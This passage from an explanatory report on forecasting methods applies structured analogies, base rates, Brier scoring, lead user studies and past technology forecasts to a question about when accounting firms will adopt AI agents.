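The range from mid-2028 to the end of 2029 depends entirely on comparing accounting with software. A partner who relies on a single analogy can choose one that supports the decision they already prefer. One who wants to hire fewer trainees could use the software comparison, while one who wants to keep hiring could compare accounting with a field where agents have made little progress and get a much later date.

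Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspect that people who look for analogies without a procedure stop once they find one that supports their forecast. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency relied on a single analogy when they approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. They considered Milford Haven, in Wales, the most comparable site, although it had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

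### Arguing over which cases count

More analogies don't settle an argument if each side chooses its own. One partner says agents are like the spreadsheet, which accountants took up eagerly. Another replies they are like blockchain ledgers, which enthusiasts expected to transform auditing but which have not. Forecasters call this reference class tennis. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable, and each side can keep answering with a different one indefinitely.

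A base rate depends on which class of cases is used to calculate it. Agents are both office software and tools that regulated professions have to approve, and these two classes may have very different success rates. The partners can limit this problem by writing down the criteria for including a case before anyone looks up its outcome, then keeping every case that meets them. If two definitions of the class seem equally reasonable, they should calculate the base rate with both and treat the difference as part of their uncertainty.

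### Structured analogies

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, designed a procedure that makes it harder to stop at a convenient case:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target situation, with a list of possible outcomes if feasible.
2. The administrator recruits people likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
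4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity to the target from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes.
5. The administrator derives a forecast using a rule chosen in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the analogy that the expert rated most similar.

The expert supplies the cases and the ratings, but does not make the forecast. Green and Armstrong reasoned that experts have useful information but are bad at combining it.

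They tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, most of which they disguised. In one, nurses threatened to strike over pay. In another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbor's new dam. Experts chose from between three and six possible outcomes for each conflict, so someone guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. The percentages below are averages across the eight conflicts:

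| Source of the forecast | Correct | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28% | – |
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% | 97 |
| Experts with one analogy | 38% | 53 |
| Experts with two or more | 56% | 44 |
| Experts with two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

The 66 unaided experts barely beat chance. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but most of the gain came from two of them. Without the dam dispute and a pay dispute in professional sport, the average advantage falls from 14 percentage points to about 5.

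Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, and the longer questionnaire about analogies deterred some people. Those who completed it may already have been more careful forecasters. The 60% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 23 forecasts across eight conflicts, or about three per conflict. People who can recall two relevant cases may simply know more about the subject.

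General experience did not have the same effect, and experts with at least five years in conflict management were slightly less accurate than those with fewer. Familiarity with the cited cases mattered more. Forecasts were right 49% of the time when experts had lived through the cases or knew someone who had, and 37% of the time when their knowledge was less direct. For the partners, this is a reason to recruit people who were present when a profession changed its tools rather than people with impressive titles.

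In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies, and 25% of those forecasts were right. The rule, applied to the same analogies, would have been right in 45% of cases.

The experiment tested forecasts of conflicts, not of technology. A few identifiable people decided each conflict, and the forecaster chose from a short list of outcomes without having to predict a date. The adoption of agents depends on thousands of separate decisions, and half the question is when it will happen. The experiment therefore supports listing and rating several cases, but it doesn't suggest that the partners' forecast would be right 46% or 60% of the time.

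### A test on the take-up of technology

Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, studied a problem closer to the partners'. They asked 55 experts to forecast the take-up of two government schemes in an EU country. One gave undergraduates up to €400 towards a laptop. The other offered parents training in internet safety and two months of broadband. For four questions, the experts estimated what share of eligible people would take up an offer. For the fifth, they estimated how many weeks it would take for half the students to join.

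| Method | Experts | Average error, as % of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 20 | 95% |
| Analogies, working alone | 20 | 87% |
| Delphi | 10 | 69% |
| Analogies, discussed in a group | 5 | 43% |

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own.

Working alone with analogies reduced the average error by 8.4%, but all of that gain came from the question about timing. On the other four questions combined, experts with analogies did slightly worse than unaided experts, with an average error of 72% against 65%. The true answer to the timing question was 3.5 weeks, and unaided experts missed it by 7.5 weeks on average, compared with 5.1 for those using analogies. Even this gain is doubtful, because the less expert half of the unaided group made most of the large errors. The more expert half missed by only 1.9 weeks,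 a smaller error than equally expert people made with analogies.

This was a weaker version of Green and Armstrong's procedure. The experts recalled only about one analogy each, and they made the final forecasts themselves instead of using a rule.

The discussion group did far better. Its five members met for three hours and pooled three or four analogies for each scheme. All five ranked as highly expert, though, and their individual forecasts before the discussion already had an average error of about 64%, so more than half of their advantage over the unaided experts existed before they met. Green and Armstrong found no benefit from collaboration. Experts who consulted others got 42% of their forecasts right, and those who worked alone got 44%. The partners lose little by having people list analogies separately and then meet to share them, but the meeting may not improve the forecast much.

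The experts also gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true answer. These ranges contained it 38% of the time for unaided experts and 36% of the time for those using analogies. Recalling a similar case evidently didn't reduce the experts' overconfidence, so the partners need some other check on their probabilities.

### The outside view

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993) proposed such a check, which they called the outside view. The forecaster begins with what happened in a class of similar cases, whereas a forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the people and the foreseeable obstacles.

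Their best-known example, which Green and Armstrong retell, comes from a team that Kahneman worked with to design a curriculum for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long they would need to prepare a proposal for the education ministry, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked a member with long experience of curriculum projects to recall comparable teams. The man said that about 40% of them had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought that the present team was probably below average, and it ended up taking eight years.

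The experienced member had known all this when he made his first estimate, but did not use it until Kahneman asked about other teams. Green and Armstrong also describe an experiment that found a similar effect. Roger Buehler and colleagues asked 123 people to predict when they would complete a computer assignment. Those who first recalled similar situations were twice as likely as the rest to finish by the date they predicted.

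After several visits to software teams, the partners are relying heavily on the inside view. They can picture an accountant reviewing an agent's reconciliations, which makes the change feel likely. If the base rate for earlier office technologies is only 30%, they should start there and look for a specific reason to go higher, such as a cause of adoption that accounting shares with software but the failed technologies lacked.

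Some forecasts have no base rate. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* gives existential risks as an example, because no such event has happened. But accountants have changed their tools often enough to give at least a rough base rate.

### How technology forecasts have scored

Researchers have checked hundreds of old technology forecasts. Their main findings include no separate score for forecasts by analogy, but do include some guidance on what other methods are good for.

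Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. If the same is true of accounting, the partners should use people's knowledge of past cases mainly to judge whether agents will spread, and adoption data to estimate when.

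In that study, a forecast succeeded if the event occurred and the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's time horizon, or about 11 months for a three-year forecast. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reported a much higher score for their own sample of 81 predictions about military technology in 2020, taken from five sources published in the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior army scientists judged the predictions 76% accurate on average. Predictions about information technologies scored 87%, and those about physical ones, such as weapons and vehicles, 65%. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar pattern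 in 100 forecasts from 1967. Judges rated fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct.

The gap between 14% and 76% probably reflects the scoring more than the forecasters. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as true if, by 2020, any developed country had a system that was tested, on sale, or in experimental use. By that standard, a 1960 forecast of supersonic airliners would have been right, although almost nobody flew on one. A forecast that agents will prepare reconciliations at some accounting firm would also pass, but would be useless for planning how many trainees to hire. Kott and Perconti also removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made", so their result doesn't show whether the forecasters were suitably confident.

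Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, examined 423 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned the study, warns against drawing major conclusions from it. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* cites a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%. The study marked the forecast as wrong because employment had reached 55% in 1985, too early to count as a success.

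In *Forecasting the future of technology by analogy*, Schnaars (2009) traced two of the 20th century's longest-running technology forecasts by analogy and concluded that the analogy misled more than it helped both times. Two prominent cases can't establish how often this happens, but they are a reason not to base a forecast on analogies alone.

### A worked forecast

"Accountants will work with agents by 2029" is too vague to score. The partners could list 20 accounting firms of about their own size and ask:

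**In November 2029, will AI agents prepare more than half of the bank reconciliations at 10 or more of these 20 firms?**

They should also write down what counts as an agent, what counts as preparing a reconciliation, who at each firm will answer, and what happens if a firm has closed. An outsider can settle disputes. Using a published statistic would be less work, but it may not last until 2029. The Census Bureau, for example, changed its question about AI twice in twelve months.

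Suppose that experts then propose four cases in which a way of working spread from one field to another. They rate each for similarity, paying most attention to whether the causes of adoption were the same. These ratings and outcomes are invented:

| Past case | Similarity (0–10) | Reached half of the second field within three years? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic bank feeds, from large companies to small accounting firms | 8 | Yes |
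| Document-review software, from litigation to company law | 6 | No |
| Claims software, from car insurance to home insurance | 5 | Yes |
| Speech recognition, from radiology to general practice | 3 | No |

One way to get a probability is to divide the ratings of the cases that came true by the total:

**(8 + 5) / (8 + 6 + 5 + 3) = 13 / 22 = 59%**

Counting the cases equally would give 50%, so the ratings add only nine points. The choice of cases matters more. Adding a fifth case that failed, with a similarity of 6, would lower the figure to 46%. Removing bank feeds as an unfair comparison would instead lower it to 36%. The partners should therefore spend more time searching for missing cases than debating whether one deserves a 5 or a 6.

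Unlike this formula, the rule in Green and Armstrong's experiment used only the most similar case, and it would simply forecast "yes" here. When they instead chose the outcome with the highest total similarity, accuracy fell from 46% to 39%. That is some evidence against pooling, but they picked a single outcome and did not test probabilities. In the electronics sales forecasts mentioned earlier, averaging several past products worked better than relying on the most similar one. Pooling also makes more sense for a hiring plan, because the single closest case doesn't show how confident to be.

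Next, the partners bring in the outside view. Suppose that 12 of 40 earlier office technologies reached half of accounting firms within three years, a base rate of 30%. Averaging the two figures gives:

**(59% + 30%) / 2 = about 45%**

Equal weighting is a judgment that four analogies are worth as much as 40 less similar cases, which is reasonable only if the four share the causes that matter. If the partners doubt this, they could give the analogies a quarter of the weight, which would make the forecast 37%. Any of the four that are also among the 40 should come out of the larger set so that they don't count twice.

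Multiplying the probabilities of the three separate claims at the start gave 24% for a similar forecast. The partners shouldn't just pick the number they prefer. If they still believe the 45%, at least one of their original estimates was probably too low, and they should be able to say which.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

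| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies alone, 59% | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Base rate alone, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Average of the two, about 45% | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The average never gets the best or the worst score in the table. It also beats the expected score from choosing one of the other two at random, which would be 0.33 if the event happens and 0.22 if it doesn't. Averaging any two different probabilities beats choosing between them at random, because squaring penalizes one large error more than two moderate ones.

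Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. A partner who believes the chance is 45% and reports 45% has an expected score of about 0.25. Reporting 60% to sound decisive would worsen the expected score to 0.27.

The partners will learn almost nothing about their skill from a single result in 2029, and it will arrive too late to help with hiring. They could write 20 or 30 smaller questions that fall due in 2027 and 2028, such as whether a given firm will let agents post entries without review by a given date. Scoring them on time takes some discipline. By March 2022, Open Philanthropy had made 2,850 predictions while making grants, but had scored only 743 of the 1,345 that were ready to score.

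For each question, the partners should record the probability from analogies, the base rate, and the average of the two. If the base rates alone score better after 20 questions, the partners have a weak reason to give analogies less weight in the forecast for 2029.

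## Results of lead user studies in product development

The accounting partners should also ask how well lead users have served as a guide before. Most of the evidence comes from companies looking for products to sell. The most cited study took place at 3M, the American manufacturer of Scotch Tape and Post-it notes.

### The 3M study

3M first tried the lead user method in 1996. By May 2000, five of its divisions had finished seven lead user projects and were funding the ideas from five of them. The divisions were also funding 42 ideas that teams had found in the usual ways, such as focus groups and customer panels. Gary Lilien and four colleagues, including von Hippel and 3M's Mary Sonnack, compared the two sets of ideas in 2002. Each lead user team had three or four people and used pyramiding to search inside and outside the target market.

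3M had not assigned teams to methods at random, so the researchers looked for other explanations for the lead user teams' better results. Von Hippel reports that they found no major differences in the teams' abilities, motivation or opportunities, and no sign that the lead user teams did better because they got more attention.

| | Lead user ideas (5) | Other ideas (42) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast annual sales in year five | $146 million | $18 million |
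| Forecast market share in year five | 68% | 33% |
| Novelty (out of 10) | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Estimated probability of success | 80% | 66% |
| Ideas for a major new product line | 5 | 1 |

The gap in probability of success could be chance, but the others are too large for that.

The sales figures are 3M's own forecasts for products that had only just gone on sale or were not yet on sale. The researchers compared earlier 3M forecasts with actual sales, found errors ranging from 30% too high to 13% too low, and cut every forecast by 25% to be safe. This uniform cut does not change the eight-to-one ratio between the two averages, so if managers were more optimistic about novel products than about improvements to familiar ones, the ratio is still too high.

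Another of the study's comparisons suggests that the forecasts for lead user products were too high. The researchers collected data on 16 major product lines that the same divisions had launched since 1950. The 14 lines with actual sales data averaged $62 million in year five, in 1999 dollars. 3M therefore expected its first five lead user products to sell, on average, more than twice as much as proven major lines. If they sold only as much as those lines, their sales would be about 3.4 times the forecast average for the other ideas, instead of eight times. That would still be an excellent result, but it assumes that none of the five failed.

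3M does not appear to have published sales figures for the five products, and a change of management would make any such figures harder to interpret. James McNerney, named chief executive in December 2000, introduced Six Sigma, a set of techniques for reducing defects and variation. *At 3M, A Struggle Between Efficiency And Creativity* (Hindo, 2007) quotes von Hippel as saying that innovation projects he had worked on with 3M "took a backseat" after that. By 2007 products less than five years old supplied a quarter of 3M's sales, down from a traditional third or more. This decline doesn't show that the lead user products failed, because even if all five had met their forecasts, they would have brought in $730 million a year, about 3% of the company's sales.

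Yamashiro and Akimoto (2016), in *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method*, conclude that the 3M study is not reliable enough, because its measure of performance is subjective and personal. They also argue that the lead user process is just one method of idea generation, like those the study grouped together for comparison. If they are right, the study compared one technique with an average of many, and one of those techniques might have done as well. Their objection to the measure is more damaging for forecasters, who need data on actual outcomes, because the study reports only managers' expectations.

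### Vets, make-up artists and surgical infection

In one of the five funded projects, 3M used advanced analogues, fields that face the target's problem in a more extreme form. Von Hippel, Sonnack and Stefan Thomke described the project in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1999. The division sold surgical drapes, the sheets that cover a patient around the incision, and wanted a breakthrough. Its team visited hospitals in Asia where surgeons could not afford disposable drapes and relied on cheap antibiotics instead. The team then broadened its goal to finding a cheaper and more effective way to prevent infection without depending on antibiotics, or even on drapes.

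The study's chain of referrals led to veterinary hospitals, which kept infection rates low even though the animals had hair, did not bathe and had no medical insurance. It also led to Hollywood make-up artists, who knew how to attach materials to skin without irritating it and remove them easily. A workshop with these and other outside experts produced several proposals, including a cheap line of drapes and antimicrobial coatings for catheters and tubes. According to von Hippel, one of the funded ideas replaced uniform precautions with measures chosen for each patient's biological susceptibility to infection.

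A forecaster could have learned something from the vets, because human hospitals were also under growing pressure to control infection cheaply. The make-up artists' solution was useful to 3M, but they were not ahead of hospitals on any trend, so their work gave no indication of how surgery would change. A company can combine techniques from several fields itself, but a forecaster needs some reason to think that people in the target field will combine them.

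Von Hippel's other example of an advanced analogue is antilock brakes, which carmakers adapted from aircraft. Airliners are heavier than cars and land faster, so their brakes have to absorb hundreds of times more energy. The salt and sand used on icy roads would also damage aircraft. Aircraft were using Dunlop's antilock system by the early 1950s, but Mercedes-Benz and Bosch did not offer their electronic system on a production car until 1978. An engineer who saw the aircraft version in 1955 and predicted it for cars within ten years would have had an excellent product idea but expected it too soon.

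### Hilti's pipe hangers

*Developing New Product Concepts Via the Lead User Method* (Herstatt and von Hippel, 1991) describes how Hilti, a construction supplier based in Liechtenstein, applied the method to pipe hangers, the steel assemblies that hold pipes to walls and ceilings. Interviewers telephoned 74 firms that install pipes and found that 36% had designed and built their own hangers, so users also invent outside high technology. The interviewers classified 22 people as lead users, and 12 of them joined Hilti's staff and two outside engineers for a three-day workshop. Two others, who had both patented their own designs, declined.

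Hilti's lead user project took nine months and cost $51,000 to get from the first interviews to an agreed product specification. A recent Hilti project that its staff considered similar, in which they visited about 130 customers in three countries, took 16 months and cost $100,000. This is a single comparison, and Hilti chose which project to use for it.

Hilti then showed the design to 12 ordinary users. Ten preferred it to existing products, and nine of those said they would buy it at a price about 20% higher. To keep the design secret, Hilti had picked users with whom it had a long, close relationship, and they may have been kinder than strangers would be. But von Hippel reports that a later evaluation found the new line to be "a major commercial success", although he gives no sales figures.

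The trends behind the project had a more mixed record. Experts had told Hilti that installers were becoming less educated, that safety standards were tightening, and that plastic should increasingly replace steel. More than 30 years later, most supports for heavy pipes in commercial buildings are still steel. The interviews could not have exposed a mistaken trend, because only people who agreed that the experts' trends were important qualified as lead users. Hilti could tolerate a mistake about plastic because it needed only a hanger that was easier to install. A mistake would harm the partners more, because the trend is their forecast. They should interview people who are well placed to judge the trend and disagree with it.

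### Which trait predicts a useful invention

Von Hippel defines lead users as people who are ahead of a trend and expect a large benefit. Franke, von Hippel and Schreier (2005), in *Finding commercially attractive user innovations*, tested the two traits separately among kite surfers, who ride boards pulled by large kites. The sport's main trend was towards higher, longer and more difficult jumps, so the researchers measured how far ahead people were by how well they jumped. They measured expected benefit by asking about problems that commercial equipment did not solve.

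Of 456 people who replied to the survey, 140 said they had thought of an improvement. Six experts from the sport judged 88 of the ideas to be meaningful innovations, and at least four of the six named 26 of these as outstanding. The researchers then estimated how strongly each trait was linked to having an idea, and, among those with ideas, to having an outstanding one. In this table of regression coefficients, zero means no link:

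| Trait | Having an idea | Having an outstanding idea |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead of the trend | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| Expects a high benefit | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| Technical expertise | 1.14 | 0.91 |
| Helpful contacts in the sport | 0.33 | 1.36 |

People who expected a high benefit were more likely to have an idea, but their ideas were no better than other people's. People ahead of the trend had more ideas and better ones. The researchers suggest that people ahead of the trend had more ideas because manufacturers seldom serve the small market at the leading edge, so the people there have to invent what they need. The two traits were only weakly correlated (0.14), so people selected for one will often lack the other.

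The partners should therefore be careful about relying on results from a software team that badly needs agents. The team will probably have tried many things, but its need doesn't make its results better at predicting what will happen in accounting, and its position on the trend the two fields share is a better guide.

The test's measure of quality has a serious weakness because the experts barely agreed on which ideas were outstanding. Their agreement scored only 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Requiring four votes out of six removes some of this noise, but the result still rests on opinions about ideas, and almost a third of the inventors had only imagined a solution.

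The study also helps set a base rate. The experts considered 30% of the kite surfers' innovations outstanding. In earlier research that the paper reviews, evaluators thought 31% of mountain bikers' innovations would spread to many users, and companies had sold or planned to sell 48% of the innovations by surgeons at German university clinics. These samples cover inventive users in general, and each percentage uses a different standard. Still, a forecaster who sees a clever solution in use should start by assuming it has a less than even chance of spreading.

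### Actual sales at Muji

Muji, a Japanese retailer of household goods, has sold products based on its customers' ideas alongside products from its own designers. *User-generated versus designer-generated products* (Nishikawa, Schreier and Ogawa, 2013) compared the sales of the two groups. In the first year, products from customers' ideas brought in three times as much revenue. After three years, their total sales were five times those of the designers' products, an average difference of 1.25 billion yen (about $16 million). They were also more likely to remain on sale for the full three years.

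Muji's figures are actual sales, while 3M's are forecasts. *How best to market a crowdsourced product?* (Fuchs, 2017) cites the 3M study as a similar result, but forecasts are weaker support than a second set of sales would be. Unlike 3M, Muji took ideas from a community of its own customers, without selecting them for being ahead of a trend or for having built anything. Some may have been lead users, but the comparison can't show that lead users have better ideas than other customers.

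Muji's choice of which suggestions to produce may also explain part of the difference. A retailer can pick the few most promising suggestions from a large community, while its designers have to fill the rest of the range. Marketing the products as customers' ideas is unlikely to explain much of it. In field experiments, telling shoppers that customers had thought of a product raised its sales by up to 20%, far short of a threefold difference.

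### Why companies stopped using the method

The lead user method has been adopted far less widely as an everyday approach than traditional user research, according to *Organisational adoption of the lead user method* (Hannukainen, Mäkinen and Hyysalo, 2017). A few organisations took it up early, and someone watching 3M in 2000 might have predicted that most large manufacturers would soon do the same.

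Cinet, a Norwegian IT company, ran two lead user projects, one on desktop computers and one on software for group work. Most of the ideas it built into the next generation of products came from lead users. The staff intended to continue working with lead users, but the company had gone back to its earlier way of developing products by the time Erik Olson and Geir Bakke followed up their study.

Hannukainen and colleagues found the same pattern at two other companies, where employees were enthusiastic after a successful pilot but did not use the method repeatedly. Trained people left, the work took a lot of time, and the method was hard to adapt to each company's circumstances. The most important obstacle was that people who knew how to run such a project struggled to teach others. 3M had relied on a small group of internal coaches to teach every lead user team.

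Researchers have tried to make the method easier. After surveying 249 people and conducting 17 interviews, Lehnen and Herstatt propose a fifth phase for putting the results into practice in *Thirty years lead user research*. *Quick identification of lead user innovations via semantic analysis of web postings* (2019) reports that one or two people can find a sample of valuable innovations in a week by using software to search users' online posts. But at Hilti, surveying experts and telephoning users took only two and a half of the nine months and a third of the money. Most of the rest went on the workshop, internal evaluation, testing and formal approval, which a faster search does not shorten.

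The partners can use this history to question what they see in software. If a team's success with agents depends on two engineers who know how to divide up the work, the practice may not survive their departure, let alone spread to another occupation. A team that has kept using agents through a change of manager and normal staff turnover, or has taught another team to use them, is better evidence that the practice can last or spread.

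### Good product ideas and accurate forecasts

A company can profit from product development even when most of its ideas fail. Suppose it funds ten ideas at $1 million each, every idea has a 20% chance of success, and each success earns $20 million. On average, the company would spend $10 million and earn $40 million from two successes. A forecaster who predicted that all ten ideas would catch on would, on average, be wrong about eight. Art Fry, who invented the Post-it note at 3M, told Hindo that it takes 5,000 to 6,000 raw ideas to find one successful business.

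A company can also improve an idea's chance of success after choosing it. One 3M team found a way to apply advertising film to trucks and buses in less than an hour instead of 48 hours, and changed how 3M sold the film so that the new process would spread faster. Hilti's engineers could redesign any part that didn't work. Neither company needed the whole market to change, because a product can make a good profit from a small minority of buyers.

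The accounting partners have this kind of control only over their own firm. They can train reviewers, choose which clients' accounts to start with, and drop whatever fails. But their forecast concerns 20 other firms, which will make their own decisions. The success of Hilti's hangers or Muji's products therefore gives the partners a good reason to copy a promising practice from software, but a much weaker reason to raise their 45% estimate.

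## Five past forecasts about software and AI

Past forecasts of how a whole field would work are closer to the accounting partners' task than product development is. Computing has many such forecasts, because people have often treated one group's machines or methods as a preview of everyone else's.

Most of these forecasts were partly right, so each one below gets three separate judgements:

- **Direction:** did the target field move towards the lead field's practice?
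- **Form:** did the practice arrive in roughly the shape the forecaster described?
- **Timing:** did it arrive by the forecast date? Many forecasters gave no date, and their timing can't be scored.

### Software factories

Doug McIlroy of Bell Telephone Laboratories compared programmers to crofters and hardware makers to industrialists in *Mass Produced Software Components* (1969), a talk he gave at a NATO conference in Germany in October 1968. An electronics engineer could choose a resistor from a catalogue, but a programmer starting a compiler asked what table mechanism to build rather than which existing one to use. Bell Labs had about 100 general-purpose machines from a dozen manufacturers, and its staff wrote much the same supporting software for each.

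McIlroy wanted an industry that sold standard software parts in many variants. A good catalogue might offer 300 versions of the sine function, combining ten levels of precision, two kinds of arithmetic, five input ranges and three degrees of error checking. Buyers would choose among these options at the time of sale, so that their programs didn't include features they never used. He used "mass production" to mean making many models rather than many copies, and he knew the comparison with manufacturing was loose because copying a program costs almost nothing.

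McIlroy was right about the direction of change. According to The Register (2008), components had become an established part of software production, helped by his later work on the Unix operating system. Programmers today routinely build applications from hundreds of components written by strangers, which they download over a network, as McIlroy suggested they might.

McIlroy was only partly right about the form this would take. He expected governments to pay for a pilot plant and software companies to take over once it was profitable. He thought users' groups could be "dismissed summarily" as suppliers, yet a large share of today's components are free and come from volunteers and from companies that share code they wrote for themselves. There is also no market for 300 versions of the sine function. Computers became so fast that one or two general versions were good enough for most programs,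 which removed the main reason to buy a tailored one.

McIlroy gave no date, although he called parts of the field "ready, if not overdue". A 2013 editorial in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's* celebrated the arrival of reuse "After 40 years in the desert", as quoted in reedmanit's *Have Software Components finally arrived* (2015).

Members of McIlroy's audience identified some of the obstacles. One objected that a programmer could write a small routine quickly, and might spend twice as long working out how to load somebody else's. This objection remained good until software could find and install parts automatically. Another delegate wanted a "computerized conversational catalogue" instead of the printed one McIlroy had in mind. McIlroy replied that online searching might not be the right answer yet.

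Other people tried to organize software development like a factory. Robert Bemer suggested in 1968 that General Electric build a software factory with standard tools and a database of past projects. According to *Software Factories*, Hitachi was the first company to use the name, in 1969. System Development Corporation, an American firm, followed in 1975–76, and NEC, Toshiba and Fujitsu in 1976–77. These companies standardized their methods, divided up the work, inspected quality and reused old code. The American factory ended in 1978, but the Japanese ones lasted, and by the 1980s some Americans saw them as the future of the whole industry.

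Michael Cusumano and Chris Kemerer compared 24 American software projects with 16 Japanese ones in *A Quantitative Analysis of U.S. and Japanese Practice and Performance* (1990), and found the Japanese projects at least as good on productivity, defects and reuse. In *'Systematic' Versus 'Accidental' Reuse in Japanese Software Factories* (1991), Cusumano argued that reuse depends on management and organisation as well as technology.

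Most software companies elsewhere still didn't organize themselves as factories. The Japanese factories often adapted similar systems for one industrial customer after another, work that suits standard procedures. The companies that came to dominate software sold one product to millions of people, and for them the hard part was deciding what to build. *Customized Software* suggests that Japanese companies' preference for made-to-order programs may have been sensible given their total costs, but most American buyers did not share it. So the Japanese factories could be better than their American competitors without being ahead of them on a common trend.

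Parts of the software factory did spread, including standard tools, shared fault records and automatic testing, but the full version remained unfinished even in Japan. *Software Development Industrialization by Process-Centered Style* (Watanabe et al., 2010), published 41 years after Hitachi opened its factory, describes how Fujitsu was still moving from assigning jobs to people to assigning them to standardized processes.

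### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. The most admired of the 1980s was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to work out which parts each customer's computer needed. DEC had tried and failed to write conventional programs for this. By early 1984 XCON had more than 2,000 rules, and it configured over 97% of the company's VAX computers. Tim Johnson's *The Commercial Application of Expert Systems Technology*, a 1984 report for the consultancy Ovum, reports that the share of systems delivered with configuration errors had fallen from 35% to 2%. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the savings at $25 million a year by 1986.

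The computer industry was then the biggest user of practical expert systems, so it was the natural lead field. Johnson was careful about generalizing from it because XCON's task was complicated but clearly defined, DEC had money and technical staff, and orders were growing so fast that the technicians had no reason to fear for their jobs. He expected American companies to have more than 1,000 small expert systems and barely 200 major ones by 1988. He said the hopes for expert systems would prove unrealistic if oil and finance companies had no results from their large projects by about 1986 and the computer industry had not come to depend more on expert systems.

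Johnson did well on these counts. At the start of 1990, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimated that several hundred mid-sized to large systems and several thousand smaller ones were working. Johnson had also forecast development tool sales of $66 million in 1990, at 1984 prices. Cutter's estimates for 1989 come to $52 million for mid-sized and mainframe tools alone.

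Of the $2.3 billion he expected American and British buyers to spend in 1990, two-thirds was for computers to run the finished systems, including about $700 million for specialized machines. But by 1989 companies wanted to run expert systems on ordinary mainframes, and Cutter Information Corp. expected the use of specialized workstations to decline steadily.

Cutter's own forecasts, which it reviewed every January, were too high even one year ahead:

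| Type of tool | Sold in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Sold in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| Mainframe | 175 | 400 | 237 |

All the sales figures are estimates, and Cutter lowered the 1988 figure for mid-sized tools from 4,500 after making the forecast. Sales grew by about a third, which would be strong growth in many industries. The newsletter concluded that company-wide use was just beginning and that 1991 and 1992 would be even better.

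The boldest forecast was *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum with Pamela McCorduck and Penny Nii. Its jacket called it a "road map to the future of business", as quoted in a journal's *Book Reviews*. The book described more than 20 companies that were already profiting from expert systems. One was American Express, whose system could decide within a second whether to approve a purchase, according to a 1988 Los Angeles Times piece with the same title as the book. Another was the chemical company Du Pont, which had over 200 systems, some built by one person in about a month.

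The book reported no failures. One of the journal's reviewers noted in *Book Reviews* that Feigenbaum had told a newspaper the authors wanted some but couldn't find any. The reviewer's employer was among the book's success stories, but not every prototype there had become a useful system. A second reviewer thought that for every system that solved a real problem, many were at best demonstrations.

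T. Grandon Gill later documented the missing failures in *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (1995). Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial systems and followed up on some of them by telephone. By 1992 companies had abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third were thriving. Systems fell out of use mainly because users did not accept them, developers left, maintenance proved difficult or companies' priorities changed, rather than because of technical or economic failures. Companies dropped the lead user method for similar reasons, even after successful pilots.

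Feigenbaum (1993) wrote in *Tiger in a Cage* that once the technology had moved past its early adopters, the response was "cautious, slow, and 'linear'". He still considered the technology powerful, but did not yet understand what was holding it back. One widely repeated forecast had put the market at $4 billion, but according to Gill the real market was about a tenth of that. The Computer History Museum later brought together pioneers of the business for a meeting whose agenda included "the demise of the industry".

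The 1988 forecast got the direction right, since companies did eventually hand many expert decisions to computers. But today's AI should not count as a success for the forecast. The companies in the book paid people to interview experts and write down their rules, whereas modern systems mostly learn from data, so an executive who followed the road map in 1988 would have hired the wrong specialists, and about 30 years too early.

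### Japan's i-mode phones

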